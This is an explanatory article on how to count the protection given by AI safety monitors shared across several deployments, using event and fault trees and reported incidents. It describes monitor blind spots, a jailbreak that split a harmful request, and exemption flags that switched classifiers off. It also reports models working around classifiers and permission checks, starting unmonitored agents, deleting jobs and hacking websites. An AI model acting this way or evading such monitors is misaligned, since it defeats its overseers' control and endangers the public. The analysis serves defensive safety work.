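# Attributing risk reduction from safety monitors shared across several AI deployments

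## What a shared monitor is and how its protection gets counted twice

A safety monitor is an automated check on what people send to an AI model and what the model sends back. It looks for exchanges that could lead to serious harm, such as one that includes instructions for making a nerve agent, and blocks them or passes them on for closer inspection. Developers usually offer a model in several ways, such as in a chat app, through an API (an interface that other companies' software can call), inside a coding agent, or on an internal platform. Each of these products or access routes is a deployment, and a monitor that screens traffic from more than one is a shared monitor.

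The people who assess the chat app, the API and the coding agent will each want to subtract the monitor's protection from their own deployment's risk. Each subtraction may be correct by itself, but together they can add up to more protection than one monitor provides, because the monitor can fail in all three deployments on the same day and for the same reason. Engineers in nuclear power and chemical manufacturing met this problem earlier, with shared power supplies and control computers, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

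### What the monitor does, and why several deployments share it

Most monitors are classifiers, machine-learned models that sort text into allowed and disallowed. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trains its classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a written set of rules, which it calls a constitution. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that, under these rules, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with the synthesis of the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents. The rules therefore have to separate acceptable from harmful requests within the same topic. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a guard model with openly available weights, notes that categories like cyber abuse and self-harm also include legitimate uses. Its constitution therefore lists contexts to allow, such as journalism and victim support, alongside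 the behaviour to block.

Anthropic's current system has two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic. The probe is a classifier that takes very little computing power and uses the numbers the model calculates internally while it produces text. When the probe flags an exchange, a stronger combination of classifiers judges it using both sides of the conversation. The company's earlier version scored inputs and outputs separately, and attackers exploited that by having the model write "food flavorings" where it meant chemical reagents, so that the answer looked harmless without the question. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company can respond to a flag by adding instructions that steer the response, stopping the response in a narrow set of cases, or taking action against the account.

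A monitor protects only the traffic that reaches it. Coverage is the share of a deployment's relevant traffic that the monitor screens. A developer may leave coverage incomplete on purpose. For example, Anthropic lets some manually vetted users work with models whose output its classifiers do not restrict. Coverage can also be incomplete by accident. Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers stayed off on its human-feedback platforms for eleven months (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026).

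The most obvious reason to share a monitor is cost. Anthropic put its current classifier system through more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, in which people hired or invited to attack the system made 198,000 attempts. A developer with a separate monitor for every deployment would have to repeat that work each time. Running the current system adds about 1% to computing costs, down from 23.7% for the first generation. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the conference paper on the system, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic, low enough that ordinary users will seldom notice it. A probe that works on a model's internal computations can also be used wherever that model is deployed.

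The other reason to share a monitor is to simplify repairs. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic expects that people will keep discovering new jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards) and that it will have to improve its defences quickly. Retraining one shared classifier can close a hole in every deployment, though the hole stays open in all of them until then.

### Putting a number on protection

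Safety engineers commonly rank a risk by the likelihood of an accident multiplied by the severity of the harm, as the textbook chapter *Safety* sets out. The credit given to a safeguard is the amount by which an assessment lowers the risk on that safeguard's account. To calculate it, one needs an occasion to count. An attempt is one occasion on which harm would follow if no safeguard stopped it; reliability engineers speak of a "demand". The miss probability is the chance that the safeguard fails to stop an attempt, and engineers know it as the probability of failure on demand. Residual risk is what remains:

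residual risk per year = attempts per year × miss probability × harm per missed attempt

The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by the miss probability. A safeguard that misses one attempt in a hundred has a factor of 100.

That is a typical value for a single pressure relief valve in a chemical plant, according to *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026). LOPA, or layer of protection analysis, is a simplified method for crediting safeguards that Bridges and Dowell co-originated. The paper insists that the miss probability cover the whole safeguard, not just the device at its centre. When several companies looked at their own plants, they found that relief valves failed with a probability of 0.001 to 0.02. The block valve in the same pipe, which has to be open for the relief valve to work, was shut by mistake with a probability of about 0.01 to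 0.04, even where it was tagged as sealed open. The committee that wrote the industry's guidelines settled on 0.1 for the whole arrangement until a site can show better, which credits it with reducing risk by a factor of 10 instead of 100. For an AI monitor, the whole safeguard includes the routing that brings traffic to the classifier and any setting that can switch the classifier off.

Published test results need the same care. Anthropic's first classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The other 14% of attacks failed even without classifiers, so the classifiers' own miss probability in that test was 0.044 ÷ 0.86, or about 0.05, and their risk reduction factor was about 20. Using 4.4% as the miss probability would give a factor of nearly 23 and credit the classifiers with refusals that came from the model's training. The newer system's figure of one high-risk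 vulnerability in 198,000 red-team attempts measures how rarely testers found such a vulnerability, and isn't a miss probability. An attacker who has found one can use it repeatedly, in any deployment behind the same classifier.

Developers' own risk assessments use a similar multiplication, mostly with words instead of numbers. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 factors each risk from misalignment (roughly, a model acting in ways its developer would find unacceptable) into the probability that it occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm left unmitigated. Credit for safeguards goes in the last factor. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the factoring as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure the factors. Another commentary, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), lays out part of the company's argument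 for a small unmitigated fraction. According to that argument, a misaligned model would probably try more than once, many of its tries would fall on a monitored surface, the monitoring would probably detect at least one, and the company would then act. Repeated tries make detection more likely if each has its own chance of being detected, but a monitor that cannot detect that kind of behaviour will miss them all.

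### Event trees and fault trees

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a family of methods for calculating the probability of an accident from the probabilities of its component events. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) traces its rise to the Apollo space program. In nuclear power, analysts use it to estimate the probability of each sequence of events that leads to core damage. The unit of analysis here is the scenario, one chain of events from an attempt to a harm, including every safeguard it must pass. A protection layer is a safeguard that can stop a scenario by itself.

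An event tree starts from the attempt and splits at each safeguard into a branch where the safeguard works and a branch where it fails. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its branches, each conditional on everything earlier on the path. A fault tree starts from the harm and traces back to the failures that could have produced it, joining them with AND where several must occur together and with OR where any one is enough.

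Wisakanto and colleagues doubt that these tools transfer to AI unchanged. Engineers can break a power grid into generators and breakers with known failure rates, but they can't divide a neural network that way, and an AI system may fail in a way that nobody included in the tree. They recommend estimates in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, over precise probabilities. The objection is fair and applies to any precise figures below. It applies less to the structure of the trees, which is what reveals double counting.

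### Three deployments behind one monitor

In this example with invented figures, a developer has three deployments: a chat app (A), an API (B) and a coding agent (C). Each deployment faces one serious attempt a year, and each missed attempt causes one unit of harm. One shared monitor checks all the traffic and is the only safeguard. In 95% of years the monitor works, and it has an independent 2% chance of missing each attempt. In the other 5%, a common-cause failure (one cause that makes protection fail in several places at once) lets every attempt through in all three deployments.

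| State of the monitor that year | Chance | Miss probability | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works normally | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.019 |
| Common-cause failure | 0.05 | 1 | 0.050 |
| Average over all years | | | 0.069 |

The table can also be drawn as an event tree. For deployment A, the tree splits first on the state of the monitor and then on whether the monitor misses the attempt. Two paths end in harm, and their probabilities add up to 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.069. This average miss probability corresponds to a risk reduction factor of about 14.5, compared with 50 in a normal year. Bad years are one in twenty but account for nearly three quarters of the average. A test run in a normal year would find only the 2% miss probability.

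The figure 0.069 is right for A, B and C individually, but a problem arises when someone combines the three figures. In a fault tree for A, the harm occurs if there is an attempt AND a miss, and the miss comes from an ordinary error OR the common-cause failure. The trees for B and C have the same structure and share that common-cause failure with A's tree, so it is a mistake to draw it as three events with separate probabilities.

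### Ways of counting too much

According to *Safety*, most safeguards make harm less likely by adding independent conditions that must hold before anything goes wrong. The reduction in risk depends on that independence. Bridges and colleagues hold that an analyst whose layers are not independent cannot use LOPA and must use event trees or fault trees instead. Slides on LOPA from Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) also present its rules as a guard against dependent failures. Bridges and colleagues observe that people usually break the independence rule by accident, and a shared monitor creates at least six ways to do so.

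- An assessor multiplies the same monitor's effect within one scenario, for instance because the classifier checks a coding agent's instructions and later its output. Bridges and colleagues have seen the industrial version, in which a company splits one shutdown system into two on paper, though a single logic unit controls both halves.
- An assessor treats the monitor's failures in different deployments as independent. In the example, multiplying 0.069 by itself three times puts the chance of a miss in all three deployments in one year at about 1 in 3,000, while the common-cause failure alone makes it at least 1 in 20.
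- A developer counts the same attacker as stopped in each deployment. Someone whom the monitor blocks in A and B and who then gets through in C appears in the records as two successes, and the harm happens anyway.
- Every deployment's assessment assumes the full capacity of one review team. If the same people read the flagged exchanges from A, B and C, an hour spent on one deployment is gone for the other two.
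- An assessor adds up what each safeguard would achieve alone. Two safeguards that would each stop 90% of attempts cannot stop 180% between them, and many of the attempts that one would stop are attempts that the other would stop too.
- A developer uses one test result as if it were several. A single red-team exercise against the classifier may support the safety claims for A, B and C, but it is still one exercise, and an attack that the testers never thought of is missing from all three claims.

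Some of these mistakes inflate the claimed risk reduction for a single deployment, and others inflate it only for the developer as a whole. A careful review of the chat app alone could miss the error about simultaneous failures, because every number in that review might be correct.

### Counting too little

An assessor can also make the opposite error and give a safeguard no credit because it has something in common with another. In Anthropic's two-stage system, the internal probe and the external classifier examine the same exchanges for the same kinds of harm, so an assessor shouldn't assume that their misses are independent. But Anthropic found in testing that each appears to catch things the other does not. The second safeguard therefore deserves some credit, though less than a fully independent one would.

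In process safety, early standards for automated shutdown systems in the mid-1990s would have prescribed a minimum reliability for a given consequence, with little regard for a plant's other safeguards. Bridges and colleagues recall that some of LOPA's originators needed the method to defend themselves against such requirements, a few of which survive. The simplified method led to errors too, and *More LOPA Misapplied* (2012), a conference paper on common mistakes, cautioned that "simplified" does not mean simple. Under LOPA's strict independence rule, the analyst evaluates a dependent safeguard with a method that can handle the dependence, rather than setting its value at zero. Giving the shared monitor no credit would put the residual risk of each of the three deployments at one unit of harm a year, compared with 0.069 when the common-cause failure is taken into account.

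## How a shared monitor fails in several deployments at once

In the running example, the monitor has a 5% chance each year of a common-cause failure that removes protection from the chat app, the API and the coding agent at once. That figure covers many possible failures, some in the classifier itself and others in the software and staff around it. They differ in how many deployments they affect and how long they go unnoticed.

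### The parts that deployments share

A monitor is a service with several parts, and deployments can share only some of them. The classifier's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and the written policy is the set of rules behind its training examples. The decision threshold is the score above which the service treats an exchange as harmful. Routing software sends traffic to the classifier, and an exemption flag on a request makes the service skip a check. The service also needs logs, machines to run on, and people who read what it flags.

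| Shared part | What fails | Deployments affected | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights | The classifier doesn't recognise some kind of harmful exchange | All that use the same weights | Only if someone finds an example |
| Written policy | The rules leave out a harm or allow it under a harmless heading | All whose classifiers learned from the policy, even separately trained ones | Rarely, if the tests follow the same policy |
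| Decision threshold | Harmful exchanges score just below it | All that use the same setting | Users complain when it is too strict, but seldom when it is too lax |
| Routing and exemption flags | Traffic never reaches the classifier | Those whose requests carry the flag, often just one | Only if someone compares traffic served with traffic screened |
| Logging | No record remains for later review | All that write to the same log | Yes if the log stops, no if some traffic never entered it |
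| Serving machines | The classifier stops or responds too slowly | All that depend on those machines | Usually within minutes if traffic stops, later if it passes unscreened |
| Human reviewers | Flagged exchanges wait unread, or reviewers misjudge them | All that feed the same queue | A backlog is visible, a repeated misjudgement is not |

No measured rates are available, so the last column is a judgement based on how the parts work. The row on written policy matters most for claims of independence, because two classifiers trained separately on the same rules can still have the same gap.

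Deployments that share a model don't necessarily share a monitor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one set of model weights that reaches users by several routes. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, whose safeguards block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with some of those restrictions relaxed for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and is open to every Claude Enterprise customer. An assessor therefore can't apply a miss probability for Fable 5.1's safeguards to the other two routes.

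Some protections apply to only one product. Anthropic found that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, its chat app, because of safety instructions in the system prompt, the text an operator places before each conversation. A company that uses the model through the API writes its own system prompt, so its deployment gets no credit for those instructions.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* also separates internal from external use. The company argues that it would be likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment in internal use, but only "somewhat likely" to do so in external use, though it expects less of this harm there to begin with.

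### Blind spots

A blind spot is a kind of harmful exchange that the monitor lets through even though every part works as designed. It affects every deployment that uses the same classifier, and it sets off no alarm because nothing has broken. Jailbreaks often exploit blind spots. The chance of discovering one depends heavily on who looks. Thezvi concludes from the August report that the UK's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels, and doubts that even the institute is near the limit of what attackers could find. If he is right, a year in which internal testing finds little is weak evidence that a shared classifier has no serious gap.

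Blind spots can also arise after the classifier flags a bad action, if a later filter discards the flag. Anthropic monitors much of its own staff's use of Claude after the fact, with a first stage that flags suspicious actions and a second that removes false alarms before people review the rest. The second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tested cases it also discarded most of the correct flags, according to thezvi. As a made-up example, if the first stage catches 90% of bad actions and the second keeps 40% of those catches, together they find 36%, a miss probability of 0.64. An assessor who used only the first stage's result would report a miss probability of 0.10.

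If the filter discards correct flags at random, a model that misbehaves repeatedly will probably still be caught. If it always discards the same kind of flag, repetition doesn't help, and every deployment that uses the filter has the same gap. thezvi makes a similar complaint about excluding steps in which the model uses no tools. He understands Anthropic's reasoning to be that such a step can't be dangerous by itself, but replies that a model could use those steps to plan or to persuade the user.

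A staff member at METR, which evaluates AI models, tried to defeat this internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic considered none of them as severe as the ones it already knew about, which included simple ways to switch the monitoring off. When Anthropic asked recent Claude models to guess the monitor's most important weaknesses, they did not name those ways. This is somewhat reassuring for now, but it is only evidence of what the models say they know, and the monitoring can still be switched off in those ways.

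### Eleven months without the biological classifiers

The best-documented failure of a shared monitor is a configuration error at Anthropic. The company has human feedback platforms, where paid workers talk to its models, rate their answers and sometimes attack them on purpose. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 those classifiers didn't run on any traffic from these platforms. About 50,000 people had access during that time and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's article on the August Risk Report. The great majority of them could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate prepared answers.

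The cause was one flag, which Anthropic had meant only for internal use. On any request that carried it, the flag turned off both blocking and logging, so nothing went to the people or programs that might have reviewed the request later. An event tree for this deployment might well have had separate branches for the classifier and later review, each with its own probability of failure. Multiplying those probabilities would have been wrong, because the same flag disabled both safeguards.

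Outside vendors had vetted the workers. According to the report, many lacked screening "capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is Anthropic's label for the lesser of two chemical and biological threats, in which someone with basic technical training gets help to make a known weapon. According to a footnote, such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors before April 2026, for instance as a red-teamer.

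Anthropic's earlier *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers among the company's protections against chemical and biological weapons, but the workers on the feedback platforms had the exemption without that vetting. The report set out to assess the company's activities as a whole, including models that run only internally, but it left these platforms out. Anthropic now acknowledges that it had not considered them "as a risk surface".

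#### The retrospective search

After finding the gap, Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message that people had sent in the affected period, with instructions to flag harmful biological content. The Next Web gives the results:

| High-risk transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams on the same infrastructure | 757 | None reported |
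| From deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| All others | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though they found a handful of conversations that could serve both good and harmful purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This is fair evidence that nothing terrible happened, but the search had limits. Sonnet 5 was acting as a monitor and, like any monitor, could have missed something. It read only the human side of the conversations, whereas Anthropic's newer classifiers judge both sides together. The sample of red-teaming transcripts is also small. If staff find nothing concerning in 30 random transcripts, as many as roughly one in ten of the whole group could still be concerning, at 95% confidence.

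The blocking classifiers stopped nothing on these platforms, so their credit there is zero for all eleven months, regardless of what the search found. Few or no people tried to misuse the access, but the number of attempts is a separate factor in the residual risk.

#### The corrected rating

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons to low, from "very low but not negligible" in February. The August report also warns that the discovery makes other, similar problems more likely. thezvi thinks this is the right thing to worry about. If someone told him they had got round the classifiers, he would consider it quite possible that they had avoided the classifiers altogether rather than found a jailbreak.

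The wider inference seems sound. A test of the classifier measures how often it misses something in the traffic it receives, so even a perfect result would have left this gap open. An exemption flag caused the error in one deployment, but any deployment with the same routing can have one. An assessor who learns of one such flag should lower the estimated coverage of the other deployments with that routing until someone has checked them.

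#### How similar errors came to light

A second failure on the same platforms became known in April 2026 through an outside tip. A handful of workers at outside labelling firms had exploited a security flaw to get an API key, which they used to access models their assignments did not cover. They had this access for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no classifiers blocking biological content. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. This limited further damage, but most of the exposure had already occurred.

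thezvi recounts three more cases from the company's disclosures:

- An employee whose use of AI was unmonitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started others, which old instructions allowed to run without permission checks or monitoring. People noticed because the agent deleted other jobs, apparently by accident.
- Filters that should have kept certain transcripts out of the training data had the wrong settings for several generations of models. Anthropic discovered this while looking into the behaviour of a recent model.
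- Models had unintended access to the open internet on 141,006 occasions in evaluations, and in three incidents hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only in a large retrospective review, which events at OpenAI had prompted.

The training-data filters don't monitor live traffic, but they failed in the same way, by doing nothing while everyone assumed they worked. No alarm on the safeguard itself revealed the error in any of these cases. The cases are few and selected, so they can't show how often such errors occur, but they suggest that a configuration error can last for months. At the end of August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that the company had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents. The company was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, which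 directly addresses the first of the three cases.

### Outages

When the classifier doesn't respond, the service around it can either stop traffic until the classifier returns (failing closed) or let traffic through unscreened (failing open). Deployments that share a classifier can have different settings. A developer might make the chat app fail closed but let the coding agent fail open, because an interruption could ruin hours of the agent's work. One outage would then leave the coding agent's traffic unscreened but only inconvenience people using the chat app.

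Failing open, or letting traffic through unscreened when the classifier is down, adds little to the average miss probability if outages are short and attempts arrive at random. Nine hours of outage a year adds about 0.001, compared with the 0.05 that the common-cause failure contributes in the running example. The added risk is larger if attackers can tell when the classifier is down, or can bring it down themselves by overloading it. Partial outages are more worrying than complete ones. If the service skips screening when the classifier exceeds a time limit, the longest and most complicated exchanges are the most likely to pass unscreened, and the overall failure rate may still look tiny.

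When a shared monitor fails closed, every deployment goes down together, and engineers come under pressure to restore service. The quickest way is often to exempt deployments from the monitor temporarily. If nobody removes the exemption afterwards, those deployments keep running unmonitored indefinitely, with no outage to alert anyone.

When monitoring happens after the fact, an outage may only delay review, because reviewers can work through the stored exchanges later. This works only if the logging doesn't fail together with the monitor.

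### Version changes

Developers often change shared monitors, usually for good reasons. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic revised the written policy behind its biology classifier to allow more harmless uses, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic then checked that the new version would still generally trigger on harmful biology and on research with both good and harmful uses. The new version blocks far fewer harmless requests than the one used at Fable 5's launch.

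A shared monitor's version can change without the people who assess a deployment hearing about it. Their claim about risk reduction then rests on tests of a classifier that no longer runs. The change is hard to notice because nothing on the deployment's side has changed, and users who meet fewer refusals are unlikely to report a fault. If the updated policy allows slightly too much, every deployment gets the error on the day it is updated. An update can also reach some deployments before others, and then two products that supposedly share a monitor have different miss probabilities for a while.

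Carrying a monitor over to a new model raises a similar problem. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Since Fable 5 has had more than one version of its biology classifier, an assessment that relies on "the same safeguards" needs to specify the version. The cyber safeguards, however, changed. They are meant to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, with fewer false alarms than at that model's launch, but they now permit searching source code for vulnerabilities at every access level.

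A classifier's miss probability can change when the model it monitors changes, even if the classifier itself stays the same. The classifier was trained on the kind of text that earlier models produced, and a more capable model may give dangerous help in a form absent from that training data. An internal probe is tied even more closely to one model, because its inputs are internal activations that a differently trained model would compute differently. Test results for the old combination of model and monitor are a useful starting point, but the new combination still needs its own test.

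### Drift

Drift is a gradual change in traffic that makes an unaltered monitor less effective. Suppose that 90% of attempts are of a familiar kind, which the classifier misses 1% of the time, and 10% are of an unfamiliar kind, which it misses 20% of the time. The average miss probability is 2.9%. If the unfamiliar kind grows to half of all attempts, the average rises to 10.5%, with the same weights and threshold. The number of flags may fall at the same time, and someone reading the statistics could mistake this for a drop in attempts.

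Drift can affect deployments at different times. A coding agent may get longer and more complicated tasks while the chat app's traffic hardly changes. Averaging the monitor's performance across deployments would then hide a serious decline on the coding agent.

The monitored model can also change. Some monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training rewards or penalises a model for this reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable, and the monitor loses information. thezvi quotes Anthropic's estimates of the share of training episodes that accidentally rewarded or penalised the reasoning: 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview, and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He says Anthropic believes the accident substantially damaged the monitoring of Mythos Preview's reasoning, though the company saw no sign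 that the reasoning had become less faithful.

The later Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If it is, monitoring would be less effective in every deployment where the monitor depends on the model's reasoning.

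### How missing coverage changes the miss probability

Several of these failures have the same effect, which is that some traffic never meets a working classifier. Let *c* be the coverage and *m* the miss probability on the traffic that the monitor does screen. Of all attempts, a share *c* × *m* reaches the classifier and gets past it, and a share 1 − *c* never reaches it. Adding the two gives:

effective miss probability = 1 − coverage × (1 − miss probability)

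With 95% coverage and a 1% miss probability on screened traffic, the overall miss probability is 1 − 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.0595, or 5.95%. Screened traffic contributes 0.95 percentage points of that and unscreened traffic contributes 5. A developer who reports only the classifier's miss probability would claim a risk reduction factor of 100, but the true factor is about 17. Even a perfect classifier would not raise it above 20, because 5% of traffic would still be unscreened.

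Under this formula, halving the unscreened share to 2.5% lowers the effective figure from 5.95% to about 3.5%, while halving the classifier's miss probability to 0.5% lowers it only to about 5.5%.

Coverage has to mean the share of attempts that the monitor screens, but developers can usually measure only the share of traffic. The two shares are equal if attempts are spread evenly across all traffic, which is unlikely when people with bad intentions can look for the unscreened route. If an exempt platform carries 1% of a developer's traffic but attracts 20% of the serious attempts, coverage is 80%, not 99%, and the effective miss probability with the same classifier is 20.8%.

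Averaging over deployments can also hide gaps in coverage. The human feedback platforms had no monitoring for biological content, so their effective miss probability was 1 (leaving aside the model's own refusals), however small their share of the company's total traffic. An assessor should calculate the miss probability for each deployment before averaging.

Anthropic's internal monitoring shows how much coverage can vary within one programme. According to the August report, which thezvi quotes in condensed form, one monitor checks the model's output for most internal users, including everything from the most common agent software. Another checks both prompts and outputs, for a 25% sample of the steps in common coding agents where tool use might have serious effects. The company also samples 0.2% of other internal API traffic that shows signs of tool use and, though not consistently, a further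 0.02% of all traffic. People then read about 50 cases a week. For a single harmful step, the effective miss probability is at least 0.75 if only the 25% sample could catch it, and at least 0.998 if only the 0.2% sample could.

Incident rates from such a system need the same correction. Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very occasionally starting other agents with the checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That percentage includes only what the monitors recognised in the traffic they covered. Applying it to unmonitored traffic requires an argument that the two are similar.

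The running example assumes complete coverage, but its average, 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.069, has the same form as the formula. The 0.95 is the share of years in which the monitor works. If the monitor worked every year but screened only 95% of the attempts in each deployment, the average for A, B or C would still be 0.069. The two cases differ only across deployments, because a bad year exposes all three together, while separate gaps in routing could expose one and leave the other two protected.

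## Calculating the combined risk of deployments behind one monitor

A developer can't tell from the average miss probability of 0.069 how often harm will occur in two or three deployments in the same year, because that depends on whether the deployments' bad years coincide.

### Splitting the calculation by the monitor's state

An analyst can calculate the combined risk separately for normal years and for years with a common-cause failure, then average the two results with weights of 0.95 and 0.05. This is called conditioning on the state of the monitor. The example assumes that misses are independent within each kind of year, so the analyst can multiply their probabilities. For instance, if the monitor is known to be working, a miss in the chat app doesn't change the probability of a miss in the API.

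In a bad year, the monitor stops none of the three attempts. In a normal year, it misses each one with probability 0.02. It then stops all three with probability 0.98³, or 0.9412, which leaves a 0.0588 chance of harm in at least one deployment. It misses all three with probability 0.02³, or 8 in a million.

| | Normal year (0.95) | Bad year (0.05) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm, in units | 0.06 | 3 | 0.207 |
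| Chance of harm in at least one deployment | 0.0588 | 1 | 0.106 |
| Chance of harm in all three | 0.000008 | 1 | 0.050 |

The same steps work for other figures. Let *p* be the probability of a state, *m* the miss probability in that state, and *n* the number of deployments, each with one attempt a year and one unit of harm per miss. With Σ for a sum over all the states:

expected harm = *n* × Σ *p* × *m*

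chance of at least one harm = 1 − Σ *p* × (1 − *m*)ⁿ

chance of harm in every deployment = Σ *p* × *m*ⁿ

If the deployments have different miss probabilities, the analyst multiplies the separate values instead of raising one value to a power. The analyst adds a separate state for a failure that affects only some deployments. For an outage where only the coding agent fails open, the miss probability would be 1 for the coding agent and 0.02 for the other two.

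### Expected harm

Without the monitor, the developer would expect three units of harm a year. With it, the expected harm is 3 × 0.069 = 0.207 units, so the monitor reduces expected harm by 2.793 units. Each deployment's share of that reduction is 0.931 units, and the three assessors can add their shares together.

All three assessors can claim credit for one monitor without the double counting that the developer is trying to avoid, because the monitor faces three different attempts and usually stops each of them. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even when the things being summed depend on one another. The addition gives the wrong answer only if the three attempts aren't separate, for example because one attacker tries each product in turn until something works.

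Nuclear analysts rely on the same property when they combine the risks of several reactors or hazards. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance, *Risk Aggregation for Nuclear Installations* (2021), average frequencies and average consequences can still be added no matter how large the uncertainties are or how much they depend on each other.

However, the expected harm varies widely around the average of 0.207 units. It is 0.06 units in a normal year and 3 units in a bad one.

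### How often breaches coincide

Suppose an assessor ignores the common cause and treats the three deployments as independent, each with a miss probability of 0.069. The chance of a year without harm would then be 0.931³, or 80.7%, so the chance of at least one harm would be 19.3%, when the correct figure is 10.6%. Assuming independence makes the monitor look worse than it is on this measure, because it understates how often harms in different deployments occur in the same year.

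For harm in all three deployments, the error goes the other way and is much larger. The true chance is 5.0%, about 150 times the independent estimate of 0.033% (1 in 3,000). This ratio grows with the number of deployments, from about 11 with two to more than 2,000 with four, because the independent estimate keeps shrinking while the common-cause failure still exposes every deployment in one year out of twenty.

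The dependence also matters for incident response. If harm has occurred in the chat app, the chance that it also occurred in the API that year is 0.0504 ÷ 0.069, or about 73%. If harm in the two deployments were independent, the chance would be 6.9%. A response team that learns of one breach should therefore immediately search the other deployments behind the monitor, even if nobody has reported anything there.

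A monitor's risk reduction factor depends on which risk the developer measures. The monitor reduces expected harm by a factor of 14.5, the chance of any harm by a factor of about 9.4, and the chance of harm in all three deployments by a factor of about 20. Claiming that it "reduces risk by a factor of 20" is therefore accurate only for the last measure and overstates the reduction in the other two.

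These results assume that misses are independent in a normal year, which is doubtful. A jailbreak that gets past the classifier in the chat app will probably work in the API too. In the extreme case, ordinary misses always coincide, so in a normal year the monitor has a 2% chance of missing all three attempts and otherwise stops them all. The chance of at least one harm would then fall from 10.6% to 6.9%, and the chance of harm in all three would rise from 5.0% to 6.9%. Expected harm would stay at 0.207. Even this extreme case doesn't change the results greatly, because the common-cause failure contributes so much of the risk.

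### One shared monitor or three separate ones

Although the independent calculation is wrong for a shared monitor, it is correct if a developer gives each deployment a different monitor of equal quality and the three monitors fail independently. It can therefore help the developer choose between the two designs.

| Harm in one year | One shared monitor | Three independent monitors |
|---|---|---|
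| In no deployment | 89.4% | 80.7% |
| In exactly one | 5.5% | 17.9% |
| In exactly two | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| In all three | 5.0% | 0.033% |
| Expected harm, in units | 0.207 | 0.207 |

Sharing a monitor leaves the expected harm unchanged, but makes at least one breach less likely and simultaneous breaches more likely. The IAEA notes that decision makers usually work with average values, but that the full distribution lets them distinguish risks with the same average but a different mix of likelihood and severity. The risks from shared and separate monitors differ in this way.

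The choice between shared and separate monitors depends on whether one breach is enough to cause the worst outcome. If the danger is that someone obtains working instructions for a nerve agent, one leak may do nearly all the damage. The developer then wants the lowest chance of any breach, which is 10.6% with the shared monitor and 19.3% with separate ones. Separate monitors are far better if the worst outcome requires several breaches at once, perhaps because the developer can contain one misused product but not three in the same week.

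When harm in two deployments is twice as bad as harm in one, the better design depends on how bad harm in all three is. If it is exactly three times as bad as harm in one, shared and separate monitors give the same expected harm. Separate monitors give lower expected harm if it is more than three times as bad, and a shared monitor does if it is less. For example, if harm in all three totals ten units, the expected harm is about 0.56 units with the shared monitor and 0.21 with separate ones.

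Separate monitors would probably each be worse than a single shared one, because a developer with a fixed red-teaming budget would have to divide it among three classifiers. If each had an average miss probability of 0.10 instead of 0.069, expected harm would rise to 0.30 units and the chance of any breach to 27%. The chance of harm in all three deployments would still be only 0.1%, so a developer who worries mainly about simultaneous breaches might still choose separate monitors.

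Assuming full independence is also optimistic, because separately trained classifiers can share a written policy, a routing system or a team of reviewers. Suppose that something all three monitors share fails in 1% of years, and that each monitor's own failures again give it an average miss probability of 0.069. The chance of harm in all three deployments is then about 1.0%, which is a fifth of the figure for one shared monitor but about 30 times that for fully independent ones. A developer who pays for three classifiers but keeps the same exemption flag on all of them may get much less diversity than it expects.

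The 5% chance of a common-cause failure is uncertain, and Wisakanto and colleagues argue that an AI system's probability of failure may also change over time, so it makes sense to repeat the comparison with other values. With a 1% chance of common-cause failure, the probability of simultaneous harm in all three deployments is about 380 times the figure calculated by assuming independence. With a 10% chance, it is about 60 times that figure. The absolute risk is very uncertain, but under any of these values an assessor who assumes independence will badly underestimate simultaneous harm.

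### The same result in a fault tree

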